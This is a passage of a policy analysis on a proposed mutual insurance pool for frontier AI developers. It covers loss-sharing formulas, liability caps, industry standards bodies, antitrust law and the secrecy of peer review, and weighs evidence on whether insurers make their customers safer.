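Friedman's shared residual liability would be a law making the industry pay what an insolvent developer cannot. Developers could stay out of a mutual but would still share each other's losses. Friedman suggests that if they formed a mutual to manage this liability, it could offer basic cover to members that meet minimum standards and more to those that exceed them.

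Friedman's formula would divide the bill by scoring each developer's riskiness, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges American banks according to measures of their finances and risk. Suppose developer A is worth $3 billion and causes $10 billion of harm, leaving the others to pay $7 billion. If the formula gives B, C, D and E scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they pay $2.8 billion, $2.1 billion, $1.4 billion and $0.7 billion.

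If B lowers its score from 4 to 3, it pays about $470 million less, and the other three pay that much more between them. If A's accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the lower score saves B an average of about $4.7 million a year. That is little reason to become safer, particularly if B can lower its score only by training a smaller model or selling less. The formula is therefore more useful for dividing losses in a way members can tolerate than for encouraging them to be careful.

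How much peers owe also depends on when their liability starts. Under what Friedman calls an exhaustion threshold, the developer at fault must first spend everything it has. A law could instead set the threshold at a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or let an official decide. The choice matters most for the richest companies. If a developer with $131 billion caused $100 billion of harm, its peers would owe nothing under an exhaustion threshold. If they had to start paying once it had spent half its money, they would owe $34.5 billion.

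Critics may object that developers will be less careful if rivals stand behind them. Friedman replies that this carelessness already exists, because a company that can't pay leaves its victims with the loss, and that shared liability only moves that loss to competitors. That is a good answer for an exhaustion threshold, where rivals cover only what the developer can't pay, but it is less convincing for the lower threshold, which relieves the rich developer of more than a third of a $100 billion loss. Besides treating the payments as loans, Friedman would discourage carelessness by denying government grants or legal safe harbours to companies that trigger payments by others.

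The proposal also has an advantage over a voluntary pool, because a developer cannot opt out of a legal requirement when an inspector delays its model. But Friedman acknowledges that the scheme works only if courts find developers liable.

### Pressure from customers, investors and public buyers

Large customers could demand that developers carry cover without waiting for Congress to require it. A bank might refuse to use A's agents unless A belonged to an approved mutual. Many businesses have a reason to make this demand because their own insurers now exclude AI.

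Their interests only partly match the public's, however. The bank wants A to pay if an agent mishandles the bank's accounts, and a contractual promise from A may be enough. Customers don't negotiate for people who never agreed to the risk, yet Weil notes that much of the danger from frontier AI falls on such people, including the victims of an attack by an agent that neither its developer nor its user directed.

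Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they have little reason to pay for cover against damages beyond that amount. But a pension fund with shares across the whole economy would also lose money if an AI accident damaged its other companies, so it might press every developer in its portfolio to join. Such funds are probably the investors most worth persuading.

Governments could buy AI services only from members, which would need less political agreement than regulating the entire industry. But a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up government work, and one with a large consumer business might lose little by doing so. The requirement would put more pressure on developers if large private customers adopted it too.

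### Offering a cap on liability

Lawmakers could reward members by capping what they may owe. Nuclear operators accepted calls to share losses under a law that also capped their liability. A cap would help a rich AI developer considerably. Suppose a company with $131 billion has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $10 billion cap would save it an average of $90 million a year, more than five times B's gain from monitoring A.

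The victims would bear that $90 million unless the government paid it. A cap higher than the developer's total assets would cost victims nothing, but it wouldn't help the developer either, because the developer could never have paid more than it owned. So a cap persuades developers to join largely by shifting losses to victims or the government. Victims might still gain on balance if the mutual paid quickly and without a long dispute over fault, but lawmakers would have to require those terms in exchange for the cap.

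California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Weil also objects that such a shield gives developers a strong reason to meet the standards but much less reason to fix dangers the standards don't cover.

In September the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people" and said the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

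### Lawsuits instead of new rules

Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On 9 October a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences for those that didn't.

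This policy could help a mutual, because companies insure against damages only if they expect courts to award them, and at present they can't be sure courts will. Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong, and both the developer and the business using the agent influence what it does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. Weil warned that nobody may be liable for some acts by agents that would be crimes if a person committed them.

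The uncertainty also weakens developers' incentive to monitor each other. If courts made A pay for only one in four of its $10 billion accidents, B's gain from keeping A careful would fall from $16 million a year to $4 million.

Two proposals in Congress would raise it again. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December, so an American developer with European customers may need cover for claims there before it needs cover at home.

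### From a federal watchdog to a private standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test the most powerful models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first, but later it would be required before a model could be released in the United States. The same month, Bessent helped develop a government plan for a watchdog that would also report to the commission.

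The government plan then stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. Gold (2026) also relayed reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. A mutual would need such companies to accept far larger obligations than a standards body would impose.

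OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

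At the end of September, a wider group of companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised the White House that they would accept independent audits and strengthen their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies set a deadline of the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet relaying the White House, gives 31 January as the deadline for the minimum standards.

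Meta and Nvidia signed this agreement after their chiefs had opposed a regulator, which suggests that rivals will join an arrangement that requires little of them and is easy to leave. Such promises can still be useful. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, sees a narrow role for self-regulators, but only alongside public oversight.

### What a mutual would add

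The planned authority and a mutual would both write standards and check whether members follow them. They differ mainly in what a member risks.

| | Planned standards authority | Mutual in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining | Probably fees and the work of complying | Premiums, and $1.6 billion after a rival's $10 billion accident |
| Who pays for A's accident | A | A and its four peers |
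| Pressure on a member that breaks the rules | Not yet settled | A higher retention, excluded activities or loss of cover |

Members of a mutual would have to pay when one of them had an accident, while the authority's members could write lax standards and pay nothing extra. Members of a mutual therefore have more reason to write strict standards, or at least to make sure that a strict standard applies to everybody else. But the authority is likely to exist first because a mutual's members would take on such a large obligation.

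Neither would start with FINRA's greatest strength, which is that American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it and the commission backs its decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA never had. A mutual's inspectors would attract the same attention.

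The authority and the mutual could work together, much as the nuclear operators' insurer requires membership of their inspectorate. The authority would set the tests, and the mutual would insure only developers that passed them. Under the Council proposal, industry money would fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of standards. A mutual that adopted such standards would have less control over its own losses, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it.

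### China and open-weight models

An American mandate would not bind a Chinese developer in its home market. In July Moonshot, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and Sacks said American demands for government approval of models were letting China catch up. Premiums alone would hardly change that race, since the $160 million a year in the earlier pricing example is about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. A month's delay could matter much more, so a mutual that wants to keep its members should reserve delays for serious dangers.

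The United States could require any developer that sells AI services to Americans to carry insurance, as ports require of foreign ships. The requirement would reach a Chinese company with American customers, provided it kept assets or paid premiums somewhere American courts could enforce a claim. It would not apply to a company that sold only in other countries, even if that company's model caused harm in America.

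Open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download and run them. Once A has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, add a safeguard or read the logs of what users do. The mutual's inspectors would lose most of their influence on the day of release. Weil would therefore treat a switch to open weights as a reason to reassess the policy. The mutual could also charge once, in advance, for the years people would use the model. If a model had a 0.2 percent chance each year for five years of causing a $10 billion accident, the pool's $8 billion share of the loss would justify a charge of about $80 million.

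Few makers of free models would volunteer to pay that. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face the planned authority's first evaluations, although they might later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that the authority's standards could keep such developers out of the market. Friedman's formula would charge makers of free models too little if it relies heavily on revenue, because a free model can spread around the world while earning its maker almost nothing.

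Lawmakers could apply the insurance requirement to the cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. These companies have assets, keep records and can switch a model off, so they would be much easier to insure than an anonymous user. Anyone with enough computers of their own could still run the same model without insurance.

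## Preventing collusion and secrecy

If every leading developer joined a mutual, a few rivals would share a contract and a budget, and would have a reason to meet every month. They could use this arrangement to restrict competition by keeping newcomers out, agreeing on the terms they offer customers or jointly holding back new models. They could also shield one another from courts, regulators and the public by setting weak standards, keeping findings secret, mounting a joint legal defence and lobbying for a cap on damages.

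Competition law deals mainly with collusion rather than secrecy. Some remedies for one make the other worse. For instance, members that know a lot about each other's models can monitor risks better, but can also coordinate prices and releases more easily.

### Three European inquiries into the shipowners' clubs

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, has examined the shipowners' clubs three times. It was most worried by the rules that stop one club from undercutting another. Under these rules, an owner who changed clubs generally had to pay the new club at least the old club's rate for the first year. In December 1985 the Commission exempted a revised version of the rules for ten years.

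When the clubs sought a renewal, the Commission made them compete more. They had all been offering the same very high limit, so owners could not buy less cover. The clubs cut the limit to about $4.25 billion. They also stopped applying the pricing rules to the part of the premium that covers a club's own administration. If an owner paid $100,000, of which $12,000 covered administration, a new club could now undercut the old one on the $12,000 but not on the other $88,000. Each club also had to publish a measure of its running costs, so owners could see which clubs were inefficient.

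The Commission approved the new arrangements in April 1999 for another ten years. It was more lenient about loss sharing than about pricing, because clubs that cannot offer such large cover alone do not reduce competition by offering it together, even when nearly the whole market takes part. The pricing rules did restrict competition, and the Commission allowed them only because loss sharing depended on them.

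In August 2010 the Commission opened a third inquiry, into whether the pool and the joint reinsurance kept commercial insurers and other mutuals out of the market. It closed the case two years later without finding an infringement, and the clubs did not have to change anything.

By the Commission's reasoning, developers could defend sharing a $300 billion loss more easily than a $10 billion one, which Anthropic could pay alone. They would also be less certain than the clubs were that their agreement was legal, because since 2004 the Commission has expected companies to judge this for themselves. A European exemption for insurance pools, which protected pools for new kinds of risk for three years, expired in 2017.

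### American law on cooperation between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also has competitive benefits, and whether the companies could have obtained those benefits in a less restrictive way.

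Under US antitrust law, greater safety is not by itself a competitive benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price for a project, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had already chosen competition and that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

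Developers that agreed to postpone their models therefore could not defend themselves just by proving that slower development is safer. They would have to show some benefit to competition, such as a reliable standard for customers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves. A mutual has another argument, because it offers insurance its members could not otherwise buy, and courts tolerate restrictions that are reasonably necessary to provide a new product.

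That argument works well for a rule that A must test a model before the mutual will insure it. A rule that no member may release any model before June goes further than insurance requires, since the mutual could refuse to cover untested models and leave A free to release them. Withholding cover is therefore both a precise sanction and the easiest one to defend in court.

Companies can also use safety standards to harm their competitors. In the 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the engineering committee that interpreted the national boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the engineering society was liable for the damage, although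 it had gained nothing.

Joint safety work might also slow the adoption of safeguards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The carmakers had allegedly agreed to share patents and to install new devices only on a common date, so that no company would gain by moving first. They settled without admitting the allegations. A developers' mutual that pools safety research could similarly remove the incentive to move first, so its members should remain free to adopt a safeguard before the others do.

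### What the insurance exemption covers

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. The exemption would probably cover a mutual's premiums and loss shares if an American state supervised the mutual. It might not apply if the founders chose Bermuda, where the shipowners' clubs keep their captive insurer.

Peer review would probably fall outside the antitrust exemption for the business of insurance. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had a committee of chiropractors judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not the business of insurance, partly because it did not spread risk and involved people from outside the insurance industry. Engineers reviewing another member's model would be in much the same position as the chiropractors.

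The exemption also excludes boycotts, which the Supreme Court defined in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Nineteen states had accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to narrow the standard liability policy sold to businesses, for instance by excluding pollution. The Court held that reinsurers who jointly refuse to reinsure a policy because they dislike its terms are not boycotting the insurer unless they also refuse it unrelated business to make it change those terms. The states had alleged enough refusals of this second kind for their case to continue, and the defendants later settled.

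A mutual could therefore refuse to insure A's untested model without boycotting A. Its members would face much more legal risk if they also pressed cloud companies to stop serving A until it gave in.

| What members do | How American law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Share losses and set premiums | Mostly exempt if a state regulates the mutual |
| Require safety tests as a condition of cover | Rule of reason, with a good defence |
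| Agree to delay their models | Rule of reason at best, and safety alone is no defence |
| Refuse cover to a qualified newcomer | Dangerous if the newcomer cannot do business without it |
| Agree on the prices they charge customers | Illegal outright |

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

These rules became a political issue in 2026. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading companies had asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for restraint. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal,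 2026).

Within a week the companies faced a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the suit accused the four of coordinating to slow AI, potentially harming people who pay for their services. No court appears to have decided by early December whether they coordinated.

The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required them to allege facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, but executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything. Several weeks of private talks might look more like an agreement. If the developers had a mutual whose rules required the delay, those rules would be a written agreement, and the two sides would argue only over whether it was reasonable.

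Losing an antitrust suit could be expensive. Suppose a jury found that an unlawful delay had cost 50 million subscribers $2 each. Courts triple antitrust damages, so the $100 million loss would become $300 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company. That is almost nineteen times what B gains in a year from keeping A careful in the running example. B's lawyers would probably advise it to stay out of any joint delay unless the law was clear.

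### The proposed exemption

In June Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption to clarify the law, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a revised version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

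The Banks-Schiff bill would protect two activities. Companies could exchange information and help one another with serious AI security risks, such as biological weapons, the theft of models or loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice stating the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The press release *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) confirms that the bill would cover agreements made through industry consortia and lists Google as a supporter.

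A mutual could use the exemption for incident warnings and for some delays. But a company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That is hard to prove in a mutual, because members expect to save money by preventing accidents. If B voted to delay A's model, a plaintiff could argue that B wanted to avoid a $1.6 billion call or protect its own sales.

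The bill's protection for sharing information excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information, but the bill does not apply those exclusions to agreements on delay. Five members might therefore claim protection for a delay that also kept a newcomer out, although they would still have to prove their purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove it, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk. Latta's June version was stricter. It required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well, and either agency could have removed the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

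Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal wrote in September that any AI proposal had slim odds of passing before the end of 2026. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

The Trump administration is hostile to a broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for protection wide enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for creating barriers to competitors. President Trump had already dismissed fears of AI as "a hoax". The companies' requests seem inconsistent with Lehane's statement that OpenAI needed no waiver, unless OpenAI was not among the companies asking, or Lehane meant only ordinary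 safety work and not a slowdown.

### Whether a mutual needs an exemption

Lawyers disagree about how much current antitrust law prevents AI companies from cooperating on safety. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that the law might block a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it. An article in Lawfare argued that fear of enforcement alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating, and suggested that Congress create a safe harbour. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* replied that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate and more room to do so than the debate implies. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

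In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies accept any loss of competition in exchange for safety. At least one would have accepted an exemption, and another thought the government should regulate the models directly. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts, so the answers provide a useful range of arguments but are a poor measure of how many lawyers hold each view.

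Guidance is hard to get. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to an article in Just Security, a company can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow when a danger is urgent. The article adds that companies can register some joint research with the government to reduce their legal risk, but that this suits formal contracts better than fast-moving work.

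Both objections are weaker for a mutual than for companies that call each other in a crisis. A mutual has formal contracts, and its founders could submit the rules for inspections, warnings and sanctions to the Justice Department a year before they need them. They could probably run most of the mutual without an exemption. An exemption would clearly help only if all members agreed to a delay, and a law limited to that case, with an expiry date, would leave less room for abuse.

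### How members could resist scrutiny

A mutual's members could do a lot of harm without breaking competition law. Suppose a better legal defence would cut the chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit against A by ten percentage points. B would save $160 million on average, as much as it gains from ten years of keeping A careful. B therefore has good reason to pay for A's lawyers and experts, and to object if the mutual's inspectors write something that would help the victims.

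A cap on damages would be even more valuable. A $5 billion cap would halve the $500 million a year that the five developers expect to pay in the original example. To save that much through safety, they would have to halve the chance of an accident at all five companies. American law also protects joint lobbying. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act to railroads that had campaigned together for laws against truckers, even though their publicity was deceptive.

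American cigarette makers took joint defence to an extreme. From 1954 they funded a research council that promised the public independent science, while their lawyers steered some of its projects and tried to keep damaging results out of court. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. They did not insure each other, but they had reason to fear a verdict against any one of them, because it would have encouraged lawsuits against them all. Members of a mutual would have the same fear and would also have to pay part of each other's losses.

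Competition law prohibits some agreements to keep secrets. In the 1970s a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that they were protecting patients from insurers' bad decisions. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an order against them, because customers and their insurers were entitled to seek that information in a competitive market. Developers that agreed to withhold the same test results from their customers could face a similar case. A mutual that only kept its own inspection reports private probably would not.

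### Confidential reviews of reactors and doctors

The main precedent for confidential inspection comes from the nuclear industry. INPO, the operators' inspectorate, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its reports on plant incidents on condition that the agency did not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, so the dispute was over what "confidential" meant.

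In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency by seven votes to four. It held that the government may keep information secret if a company provided it voluntarily and would not normally release it. The majority wanted companies to keep volunteering information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. The decision allowed companies to make information confidential largely by routinely hiding it. Critical Mass had also argued that the agency could compel INPO to hand over the reports, but the majority left that choice to the agency.

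Hospitals have similar protection. When doctors review a colleague's mistakes, the laws of almost every state keep at least part of the review out of malpractice trials. These laws normally protect the reviewers' discussion and conclusions, while the patient's medical records remain available. A mutual could follow the same rule, so that victims would get A's logs and test results but not the inspectors' opinion of A's management.

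Doctors have also used peer review against competitors. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, declined a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later helped lead a hospital review of his work, and he resigned rather than risk expulsion. A jury found that the clinic's doctors had acted to remove a competitor, and the trial court tripled Patrick's antitrust damages to almost $2 million. The Supreme Court restored the verdict in 1988.

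By then Congress had passed a law that protected reviewers from damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, investigated the facts and gave the doctor a fair hearing. In exchange, hospitals had to report serious sanctions to a national data bank, which other hospitals consult but the public cannot search by name. Many hospitals seem to have avoided reporting. In 2009 the advocacy group Public Citizen found that nearly half had not reported a single doctor in the data bank's first 17 years. Some may have had nothing to report, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them.

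### Does secrecy make members candid?

Confidentiality helps inspectors get candid answers. Suppose an engineer at A tells them, "We skipped the test because of the launch date." If a court can read the inspectors' record of that statement, it could cost A and its peers billions. Next time, A's lawyers will attend the interview, and the inspectors will learn less. INPO's evaluators also pass on impressions they cannot fully document, which they could hardly do if every report might appear in a newspaper.

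But the secrecy that makes this candour possible keeps the public from knowing about dangers nearby. People living near Peach Bottom, for example, had no way to know that INPO had given the plant its worst rating more than a year before the shutdown. Secrecy also prevents legislators from telling whether an inspectorate is strict or lenient, and so whether they should replace it.

It is difficult to test how much candour depends on secrecy, because nobody can count the admissions people did not make. Florida's voters gave patients access to records of medical mistakes in 2004, which removed much of the hospitals' protection there. But a fall in recorded mistakes afterwards could mean either that care became safer or that doctors reported fewer of their mistakes.

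Aviation suggests that much of the conflict is avoidable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents and publishes detailed reports naming the airline and the probable cause. Federal law bars victims from using the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use the underlying facts. Airlines therefore have less reason to fear the reports, and the public can still read them. The board is a government agency that can demand evidence, whereas a mutual depends more on cooperation. Even so, legislators could extend the same legal protection to a mutual that publishes its findings.

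### Safeguards against both dangers

The mutual would be harder to use against newcomers if it published its entry tests, the deposit it requires and its method of setting premiums, and if an independent panel heard appeals from rejected applicants. Few start-ups could join if every member had to prove that it could pay a $2 billion retention, but a member worth $3 billion could leave its peers with a $7 billion bill. The mutual could offer smaller companies a lower limit and a smaller retention until they grow. If the law made cover compulsory, it should also require the mutual to accept every developer that met the published conditions, much as American states arrange cover for drivers whom no insurer will willingly cover.

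Independent directors should control admissions, sanctions and publication, where one member is most tempted to harm or protect another. The members could keep control of investments and ordinary administration. The directors' independence depends largely on who appoints them and sets their budget. Directors chosen by the five chief executives may not stay independent for long, so an outside body could nominate them for a single fixed term. The members could also commit the inspectors' budget several years ahead, so that they could not cut it after an unwelcome report. Permanent inspectors should have to wait before taking a job with a member. These rules would deprive the mutual of some expertise, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to.

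Giving regulators access to the inspection reports would probably help more than any change to the board, because an agency that reads them can notice when a serious finding leads to no action. Under the *Critical Mass* decision, a report that a developer voluntarily gives to a federal agency has a good chance of staying confidential, so developers have less excuse to withhold it for fear of public disclosure. The agency would need technical staff and some power to act. However, a regulator that comes to rely on the mutual's reports may stop making its own inspections.

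Delayed publication would give members time to repair a weakness before attackers learned about it. The mutual might warn its members and the government at once, then publish the finding after the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first. Without a fixed deadline, A could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. Independent directors could extend the deadline for a specific danger, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon. The public version could leave out the developer's name, although outsiders would often guess it. Delayed publication would also improve the Banks-Schiff bill, which would keep notices of agreed delays from the public indefinitely. The companies could publish a short version of each notice a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors.

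Members should also have to report serious incidents outside the pool, so that the members cannot vote to keep them secret. California's SB 53 has required this of large frontier developers since January 2026. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. But three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, so the law will not cover many near misses that a mutual would want to study. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $10 billion lawsuit. A mutual could add a stronger penalty by making a member repay the whole claim for any accident whose warning signs it had hidden. Employees would also need a protected way to report, because they may be the only people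 who know that a company has broken the reporting rules.

A ban on exchanging prices and release plans is the simplest safeguard to write, and the law mostly requires it already. It is harder to apply, because inspectors need to know when a member intends to release a model. They could keep the date to themselves and send the other members only technical warnings. Premiums might also reveal secrets. If they depend on computing power, competitors could infer from a sudden rise in one member's share that it is training a large model. An outside actuary could calculate the premiums and show each member only its own. A lawyer should attend the members' meetings and keep a record that competition authorities can inspect.

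The mutual's charter could also forbid it to lobby for caps on damages. Its members could still lobby through their own companies or a trade association, so the ban would do little to prevent caps. It would at least stop members from presenting a request for lower damages as the advice of a safety inspectorate.

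## Telling whether a pool reduces harm

A mutual's inspectors can reduce risk even when the mutual as a whole makes accidents more likely. Suppose A's yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent without insurance. Insurance makes A careless and raises the chance to 2 percent, and inspectors then bring it down to 1.5 percent. The mutual could truthfully report that its inspectors had cut A's risk by a quarter, although A would be 50 percent more likely to have an accident than if it had never joined. That mutual would fail Trout's test. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurance passes it.

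### The case for insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. An insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which precautions work, and it loses money if it judges a risk badly. It can also offer a lower insurance price to customers who take a precaution and let each one decide whether the saving is worth the cost, whereas a regulator usually has to require the precaution of everybody or nobody.

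In the running example, if A drops its safety tests and its yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, the pool's expected payments rise by $80 million a year. If the mutual noticed, it could add that amount to A's premium. A would also expect to pay $20 million more through its retention, so it would face the full $100 million cost of the extra risk. Accurate pricing would restore all the incentive for care that pooling removes, but the mutual would have to know both that A had dropped the tests and how much that raised its risk.

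The best-known success is the institute that American car insurers fund to test cars. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue write that the car institute's ratings are often stricter than the government's, and that the insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout points out that three insurers with 80 percent of the market can agree to pay for such work much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. The example shows that insurers will fund research that benefits everyone if a few of them bear most of the losses. It is weaker evidence that insurers can control their customers. The institute rates carmakers, and the insurers' customers are mostly drivers, whereas a developers' mutual would have to give bad ratings to its own members.

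Workplace insurance is closer to that situation. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for workers' injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent safety engineers to factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. But machines also improved in those years, and the new liability would have made employers more careful even without insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that basing premiums on an employer's own record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Injuries were common enough for that record to be evidence of how safe an employer was, which isn't true of AI catastrophes.

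### What cyber insurance failed to do

In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disputed what they called the "regulation thesis". Sceptics like them, in Trout's paraphrase, see insurers' safety work as "just a Band-Aid for a problem created by insurance".

The strongest example in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is insurance against hacking. They begin with a meeting in October 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years. Supporters of a developers' mutual have much the same hopes.

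The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security got little or no discount. Insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical tests. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second login check, even if it had forgotten to switch the check on for some old accounts. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

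Insurers also learned little from their own claims. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. Those lawyers sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been missing, in case it helped someone sue. Brokers and clients also pressed for light assessments, and an insurer that insisted on a thorough one could lose the client to a competitor.

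The history of cyber insurance shows that a market can grow for years without insurers learning which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so their evidence doesn't establish that insurance made companies less secure.

Trout replied in January 2026 that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls that every customer must have. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage some risk, because a company that does more of a dangerous activity pays more. If A's premium depended on its computing power, for instance, A would pay more to train a larger model, but it would pay the same whether or not it tested the model properly.

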